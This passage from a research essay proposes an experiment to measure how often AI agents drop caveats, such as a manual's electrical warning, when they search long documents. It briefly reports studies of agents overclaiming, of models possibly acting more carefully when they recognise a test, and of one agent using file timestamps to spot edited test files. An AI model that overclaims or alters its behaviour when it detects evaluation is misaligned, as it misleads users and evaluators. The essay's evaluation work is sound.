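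Even so, unlike the others, this experiment measured whether agents pass on a caveat. The tool showed the caveat directly to the agent, and it was about the search, not the subject of the document. In the filter example, grep does search the whole manual, so its message would be accurate. A note that the agent had seen 20 of several thousand lines might make it qualify its answer, but the technician would not learn about the charge from it.

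Jeffries also wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to compare each tool's messages with its code. The agent found the two faults still present in the archive's system and twelve others. It also found that the file search in Hermes, an open-source agent, cuts matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. In a file that stores each paragraph as one line, this could remove an exception at the end of a long paragraph.

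### Reading a short document in full

If an agent reads the whole manual, a search can't leave out a caveat. This costs less per question when many people ask about the same document, because the prompt containing it can be stored and reused. According to Anthropic, storing a frequently used prompt can cut costs by up to 90% and more than halve the delay.

It is less clear how short a document should be to be read in full instead of searched. Models did better searching the invented bank's documents, even though these were just short enough to meet Anthropic's advice for skipping search. GPT-3.5 did better with full pages, but those were far shorter. The backup unit's manual would fall between the two, at about 48,000 tokens if each page has about 400. Current models may handle that length well, but neither test shows that they do.

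### Repeating the warning where it applies

A writer can also fix the manual by repeating the warning beside the instruction to open the panel. Brådland, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A New HOPE*, give a similar example. One passage says that Joe may exceed the speed limit because he is a professional driver, and another says that such exceptions apply only during the day. They repair the first passage by adding "during the daytime".

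They didn't test that repair on real documents. Instead, they split 131 documents in eight ways and measured how much a model's answers based on one passage changed when it also saw other passages. Answers tended to be more factually correct when passages depended less on the others, but the correlation was only 0.136, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

Other studies suggest that position and layout matter to AI readers. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a tool that had changed, comparing those that had used the old version with those that hadn't. When the documentation was complete, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, while experienced agents succeeded in only 26 to 49% because they repeated their old commands. An instruction to read the documentation helped when it was next to the user's request and the documentation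 contained the answer. But having the right information in view wasn't always enough, since experienced agents succeeded only 49% of the time even when they could see the tool's current definition, which listed the new field.

*REM* (2026) stored the record of an earlier coding task in several forms and measured what share of the names in each, such as file and function names, agents later used. Agents used 64.7% of the names in a short document arranged by phases of the work, 45.7% of those in a prose summary and about 27% of those in the raw log. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), documentation with a page for each kind of record and how to create it helped agents find critical details, while reference-style pages led them to use needlessly complex approaches. The two sets of documentation were for different products, so layout may not be the only cause.

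A warning also has to be where an agent will read it before acting. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found no case in its records of a coding agent going back to the documentation to check its work, so a warning at the end of a procedure could come too late.

None of these studies moved a warning within a manual and measured whether agents passed it on. The closest result is from the invented airline, where agents were more likely to refuse an improper payment if the conditions for paying were part of a step-by-step checklist. Repeating a warning also means that someone has to update every copy when it changes.

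### Too many warnings

An agent that looks for every warning may include so many that the relevant ones are hard to notice. Suppose the backup unit's manual contains 60 warnings, of which three apply to changing the filter. The agent finds them all and judges with 90% accuracy whether each one applies. On average, its answer will include 2.7 of the three relevant warnings and 5.7 of the 57 irrelevant ones, so about two thirds of the warnings in the answer don't apply. If its judgments are 99% accurate, only about 16% don't apply.

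Extra text can also make the main answer worse. Brådland and colleagues cite a study in which distracting passages on the same topic lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 18.0%. Newer models probably cope better, but Chong still saw a smaller drop with current ones. On a 48-page guide, loading whole pages lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.83, possibly because the extra text diluted an answer that ordinary search already handled well. On the 118-page UN staff rules, the same method raised the score from 2.83 to 4.33. Chong tested only one question on each document.

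If a warning is repeated only at the steps where it applies, the writer has already done much of this filtering. Repeating all 60 warnings at every step would add irrelevant ones to every search result.

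## How to measure the effect directly

Lin and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 came closest to a direct measurement, because it scored the conditions attached to an answer both when the model searched and when it had the whole page. But the pages were short and the system could search only once. The experiment proposed below would run a similar test with current agents and long documents. One model would answer the same questions by searching the documents and by reading them in full, and the researchers would count the caveats it keeps each way. All the results in the worked example are invented.

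### Documents, questions and caveats

The researchers start with real documents that people consult for answers, such as drug labels, equipment manuals, insurance policies and software documentation. Each document must fit easily in the model's context window but be long enough that an agent would normally search it. About 20,000 to 150,000 tokens would suit current models.

Two experts, working separately, then list the caveats in each document that change the right answer or action for a particular user. A caveat belongs on the list if a competent person reading the document without it would answer or act differently. The experts include the warning about the charge inside the battery backup unit, because a technician who knows about it waits ten minutes before opening the panel, but leave out a note that the photos may show an older model. A third expert settles any disagreements.

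Each caveat needs a question from a user who doesn't know about it, such as "How do I replace the air filter?" The experts record the exact lines that state the caveat and what an answer must say to count as reporting it. If the agent has to act, they also record which actions respect the caveat. They finish this list before any model runs, as the researchers did with the planted defects in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

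Each question also has a twin to which the caveat doesn't apply, much like Devanathan and colleagues' paired tickets. In the twin of the filter question, the technician switched the unit off yesterday. Without twins, a model that attached every warning to every answer would get a perfect score.

The worked example uses 200 caveats from 50 documents, four from each.

### Four versions of each document

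| Version | Where the caveat is | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beside | In the sentence after the claim it limits | Whether the model reports a caveat that a search will almost certainly surface |
| Far | In the same words, at least 500 lines away | The effect of distance |
| Reworded | Equally far away, in words that the question doesn't contain | The effect of vocabulary |
| Removed | Nowhere | How often the model supplies the caveat from memory or by guessing |

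An agent picks up search terms from what it reads as well as from the question. After opening the filter instructions, it might search for "panel" and find the warning in the preface. The reworded caveat and the heading above it therefore have to avoid the distinctive words in both the question and the instructions. A program can check for shared words, and the experts confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

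If searching makes agents miss caveats, the gap between searching and full reading should be small when the caveat is beside the claim and larger when it is far away or reworded. A gap of the same size in all three versions would suggest another cause, such as agents giving shorter answers after a search.

### Four ways of reading

In the free-choice condition, the agent has its usual tools and instructions and decides how much to read. This shows what happens in practice.

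In the search-only condition, the agent can run any number of searches and open up to 100 lines around any match, but it can't page through the file from the top. Searches are unlimited because a limit could itself cause the agent to miss caveats and warnings.

In enforced full reading, the software puts the whole document into the prompt, so the agent can't skip any of it. A document too long for the prompt would have to go through the model in portions while it keeps notes, which is a different and possibly worse way of reading. In *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.0 out of 100 on questions about long texts when it processed every portion and 78.8 when it chose which portions to read. At 448,000 tokens, the model scored 10 points higher when it chose.

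Notes can also lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and has to keep summarising its history in a limited space, so it will eventually forget some of the results. An agent reading a long document could similarly lose a warning on page 3 from its notes before reaching page 84. The main comparison should therefore use only documents that fit into one prompt.

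In the last condition, the prompt contains only the passage with the claim and the caveat. If the model still leaves the caveat out, neither searching nor document length is the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check when they gave their agents only 100 documents to sort.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the company that hosts the model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two hosts, and the model missed 61% of the planted defects on one and 42% on the other. That 19-point difference is likely larger than the effect of searching instead of reading in many cases.

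Testing 200 caveats with three ways of reading and four versions takes 2,400 runs. Supplying each caveat directly, once in its original wording and once reworded, adds 400. The main comparison, between search only and full reading on the far version, needs 400 of the 2,400 runs, so a team with little money could start there.

### Why the prompts can't mention caveats

If the prompt asks for warnings, the agent will search for them, and the experiment will test whether agents can find what they are told to look for. The clinical trial protocols already showed that agents are good at collecting exclusions on request. The worry is about users who don't know there are warnings to ask for.

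The question, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions should leave out words such as "caveat", "exception", "warning", "safe" and "thorough". They should also leave out "be concise", which encourages the agent to omit caveats. The question should sound like something a user would type and must be identical in every condition.

Neutral wording also makes the model less likely to recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. OverclaimBench kept its prompts neutral for this reason but couldn't rule the problem out.

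A separate set of runs should test whether an instruction such as "mention any warnings that apply" helps, since that would be a test of a remedy.

### What to record

| Measure | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Surfaced | Every line needed to understand the caveat reached the model |
| Reported | The answer states the caveat with the right condition, number and direction |
| Respected in action | The agent does what the caveat requires, even if it never mentions it |
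| Disclosure of unread text | The agent read only part of the document and tells the user so |
| False or irrelevant warnings | The answer contains a warning that isn't in the document or doesn't apply to this user |

A model keeps a caveat if it reports it correctly or respects it in its actions. If there are $N$ relevant caveats and the model keeps $K$ of them, then

$$\text{caveat retention} = \frac{K}{N}$$

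$$\text{search penalty} = \frac{K_{\text{full}} - K_{\text{search}}}{N}$$

The last two measures in the table aren't part of these formulas, but researchers should report them alongside the penalty. An agent that says "I only read the maintenance chapter" has still missed the warning, but it has given the technician a reason to check the rest. Counting false and irrelevant warnings shows whether a method keeps more caveats only because it adds more warnings of every kind.

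A program can work out which caveats a run surfaced by searching all the text that tools returned to the model for the lines the experts listed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* has a workable rule for matching them. The program ignores differences in spacing and counts a line only if it appears whole within a single tool result, though different lines can come from different results. A line that a tool cuts short therefore doesn't count.

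Several details can distort the count:

- The program has to leave out the agent's own writing, or a caveat the model remembered would look as if the agent had found it.
- If the document states a caveat twice, either statement is enough.
- Results that the software saved to a file don't count until the agent opens the file.
- Text that only a sub-agent saw needs its own label, because the main agent may never have received it.
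- The log should show whether the harness had cleared a surfaced caveat from the context before the model wrote its answer.

### A worked example

Suppose the model keeps 138 of the 200 caveats with full reading. With search only, it surfaces 130 and reports 110 of them. It also reports two others that it never surfaced, presumably from memory, so it keeps 112 in total. Retention is 69% with full reading and 56% with search only, so the search penalty is 13 percentage points.

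The searching model lost 88 of the 200 caveats. Of these, 68 were retrieval losses, where the search never surfaced the caveat, and 20 were reporting losses, where the search surfaced it but the model left it out. The search missed 70 caveats in total, but the model supplied two of them anyway, so those two don't count as losses.

It would be wrong to conclude that full reading rescues all 68. The same model lost 62 caveats with the whole document in front of it, and some of those are probably the same ones. This table compares the two methods caveat by caveat:

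| | Search kept it | Search lost it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading kept it | 98 | 40 | 138 |
| Full reading lost it | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Full reading kept 40 caveats that searching lost, but it also lost 14 that searching kept. The difference of 26 is the 13-point penalty.

When searching, the model reported 85% of the caveats it found, compared with 69% when it had the full text. If it kept reporting 85%, it would need to find about 163 caveats instead of 130 to match full reading. Better searching could therefore close the gap in this example without finding every caveat.

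### Whether the difference could be chance

The 98 caveats that both methods kept and the 48 that both lost can't show which method is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 54. If the method made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to fall either way, and the split would be close to 27 and 27. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

$$z = \frac{40 - 14}{\sqrt{40 + 14}} \approx 3.5$$

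A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,500 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the penalty is about 6 to 20 points. This formula is too rough when there are few disagreements. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models' test results, switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

A team might instead test the two methods on different sets of caveats. The number needed then depends on the difference the team wants to detect. Suppose true retention is $p_1 = 0.80$ with one method and $p_2 = 0.65$ with the other, with an average of $\bar p = 0.725$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

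$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 138$$

That makes 276 caveats altogether. Testing both methods on the same caveats is usually more efficient, because a caveat that is hard to keep with one method tends to be hard to keep with the other. In the worked example, this reduces the standard error of the penalty from 4.8 points to 3.6.

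Caveats from the same document aren't independent pieces of evidence, although both calculations treat them that way. They share a layout, a vocabulary and often a section, so an agent may find all of them or miss all of them depending on whether it opens the chapter on safety. Fifty documents with four caveats each therefore provide less evidence than 200 documents with one each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage.

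*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a standard formula for the size of this problem, known as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the average number of caveats per document, and $\rho$ says how alike the results within a document are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of caveats by the design effect gives the number of independent caveats they are worth. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2:

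| Source of the 200 caveats | Design effect | Equivalent independent caveats | 95% interval for the 13-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 documents, one each | 1.0 | 200 | 6 to 20 |
| 50 documents, four each | 1.6 | 125 | 4 to 22 |
| 10 documents, twenty each | 4.8 | 42 | -2 to 28 |

With ten documents, the same counts no longer rule out a penalty of zero, so adding documents is better than taking more caveats from each one.

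Researchers won't know $\rho$ in advance, so the final analysis should estimate the uncertainty from the results. Miller gives a formula for paired differences in clusters, and Chandrahas's library resamples whole clusters (here, documents). These methods need a reasonable number of documents. *GYROval* gives a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals fail on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It instead models each cluster's success rate separately.

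A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Miller calculates that if questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at each one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. More attempts can cut it by at most two thirds, so two to four are enough. The researchers should first average the attempts at each caveat, because counting each attempt as a separate caveat would make the result look more precise than it is.

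The design also allows dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. The researchers should specify the main comparison before they start and correct the others for multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

### Checking the judge

A program can check an agent's actions, but checking whether 2,800 answers report the caveat requires reading them. A language model can do most of this reading. Given one caveat from the experts' list and an agent's answer, it decides whether the answer states the caveat correctly. It checks one caveat at a time because models are poor at noticing omissions unless they are told what to look for.

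The judge shouldn't know which method produced the answer. It should also have to quote the sentence that states the caveat, so a program can confirm that the sentence is there. Devanathan and colleagues required quotations when their judge checked agents' files for rules, and they rejected any finding whose quotation didn't match the text exactly.

People then label a sample of the answers to measure how often the judge is right. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of reported caveats that it recognises, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of missing caveats that it correctly marks as missing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two figures to correct the judge's score $p$:

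$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose people would find the answers in the worked example exactly as described, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The judge would credit the model with 65% of the caveats after full reading and 55% after searching, so the penalty would appear to be 10 points instead of 13. Applying the formula to the judge's figures recovers the correct ones.

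A judge that makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other is a bigger problem. Answers written after full reading may be longer, with the caveat in the middle, where the judge is more likely to miss it. If the judge recognised only 75% of the reported caveats in those answers, measured retention would be 55% in both conditions, hiding the penalty for searching. At 70%, searching would appear better.

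*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in a comparison of two models on biology questions. One judge's accuracy was close to chance on one model's answers and clearly higher on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same accuracy figures produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In a comparison of searching and reading, the model stays the same, but the answers could still differ enough to affect the judge's accuracy. People therefore need to label a separate sample for each condition.

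Those samples can't be very small. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers. An experiment with two conditions would need about 400.

Running the judge several times shows whether it is consistent, but isn't a substitute for this, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

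### Flawed answer keys

The experts' list could also be wrong. Xiao and Cai audited nine public tests, rescored answers that models had already given, and found that errors in the answer keys and scoring programs could change the results substantially.

One of the tests, RuleArena Tax, has 300 tax cases. The tax form in these cases requires entering zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the reference answers skipped that step. Correcting the program changed 27 of the reference answers and shrank the gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to 4. The skipped instruction is an exception to a rule, so models had lost marks for respecting a caveat.

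The answers to another test were amounts of tax, and its scoring program deleted the decimal points. An answer of $259,487.13 became 25,948,713 and counted as wrong. The program also rejected every correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, each of three models had between 87 and 91 of 96 answers accepted, up from 8 or 9.

Other scoring programs were too lenient. In one office task, the agent has to tell managers what some equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong verdicts on the budgets, and the replies got full marks. A scheduling task allowed gaps of at most one hour, but its checker allowed 24 hours.

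A correct total can also come from two mistakes that cancel out. In a case about a woman who supports her father, the reference program counted the father's tax exemption twice and left out the woman's own, which gave the right sum of $4,000. An agent can likewise take the right action without understanding the caveat. The twin question is a partial check for this.

The proposed experiment also needs a rule for missing answers. ConditionalQA's scoring program leaves them out of the average. Gemma gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58.0 to 47.2 when Xiao and Cai counted those as zero. If an agent runs out of steps or context without answering, the experiment has to count that run as a missed caveat and keep it in the total.

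Xiao and Cai also found a question whose excerpt from the law lacked the tax rates needed to answer it. The removed version of each document leaves out needed information on purpose, so it needs its own answer key. Correcting a key later only requires rescoring the existing answers, but changing the text requires running the models again.

Xiao and Cai relied on models for much of the review, without subject experts. But they found serious faults in tests that other researchers were using, so a new test needs checking before anyone trusts its scores.

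Devanathan and colleagues checked their support tickets in three ways that would work here with small changes. They wrote a program that followed the rules perfectly and confirmed that it passed every ticket. People who hadn't seen the answers checked that each ticket had only one right outcome. The researchers then altered each expected result to make sure the scoring program detected the change. For caveats, an answer that states every one correctly should get full marks, and the same answer with "ten minutes" changed to "two minutes" should lose one mark.

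### Edited documents, memory and unequal effort

A model can sometimes tell that a document has been edited. For example, it might notice a warning that interrupts a list of steps because the warning is out of place. Devanathan and colleagues matched their important files to the background files in length, format and naming, but some agents still found other clues. One used file timestamps, recorded to the nanosecond, to identify pages that a script had changed.

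It is safest to move existing sentences instead of adding new ones, and to fill the gap with an unimportant passage so that the length stays the same. The researchers should also test the agents on the unedited documents. If the search penalty is much smaller there than on edited documents with the caveat at a similar distance, the editing probably caused the difference.

Models may have seen popular documents in training. This would probably make the penalty look too small, because a model that remembers a warning can report it without finding it. The version with the warning removed shows how often this happens. Researchers can also change a detail in both conditions, such as ten minutes to 25. If the model still answers ten minutes, it is relying on memory. Using internal company documents, or documents written after the model was trained, avoids most of the problem.

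If the test is published, future models could train on it. For this reason, OverclaimBench does not include its files or list of defects online. The plan is to share them with vetted researchers on request.

The two methods also use very different amounts of text. On MExAS, Claude Opus 5.5 used 2.56 times as many tokens as its collections contained, while the two GPT agents used 0.06 to 0.08 times as many. The amount a model reads has to differ because the experiment tests that difference. But both methods should have the same allowance for reasoning, and the model with the full text should also have several turns.

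The two methods can still differ in cost when reasoning is equal, and cost may matter more to a company choosing between them. A second comparison could let the searching agent continue until it has spent as much as a full reading costs. If it then misses no more caveats than the reading agent, it was missing them because it stopped too soon.

### Results that would confirm or refute the worry

The researchers should decide in advance how large a penalty would matter. Five points might be a reasonable threshold for equipment manuals, where one missed warning can injure someone.

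| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The penalty is small when the caveat is beside the claim and above five points when it is far away or reworded, and most of the extra losses are retrieval losses | Searching makes the model miss caveats, as the worry predicts |
| The whole confidence interval is below five points in every version | Searching does little harm with this model and these documents |
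| The penalty is large with search only, but free choice keeps about as many caveats as full reading | Searching is risky, but the agent reads enough when it can choose |
| Both methods lose many caveats, and the model keeps nearly all of them when they are supplied directly | The model has trouble with long documents however it reads them |
| The model loses many caveats even when they are supplied directly | The main problem is reporting, and better searching won't fix it |

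A penalty that isn't statistically significant wouldn't on its own show that searching is harmless. In the worked example, which uses ten documents, the interval runs from -2 to 28 points, so the result is consistent with both no harm and very serious harm.

With 50 documents, the interval runs from 4 to 22 points. That would be good evidence that searching loses caveats, but not quite enough to show that the penalty is above five points. The invented result also covers only the version where the caveat is far from the claim. If the penalty were also 13 points with the caveat right beside the claim, distance couldn't be the explanation, and the researchers would have to look for another difference between searching and reading.
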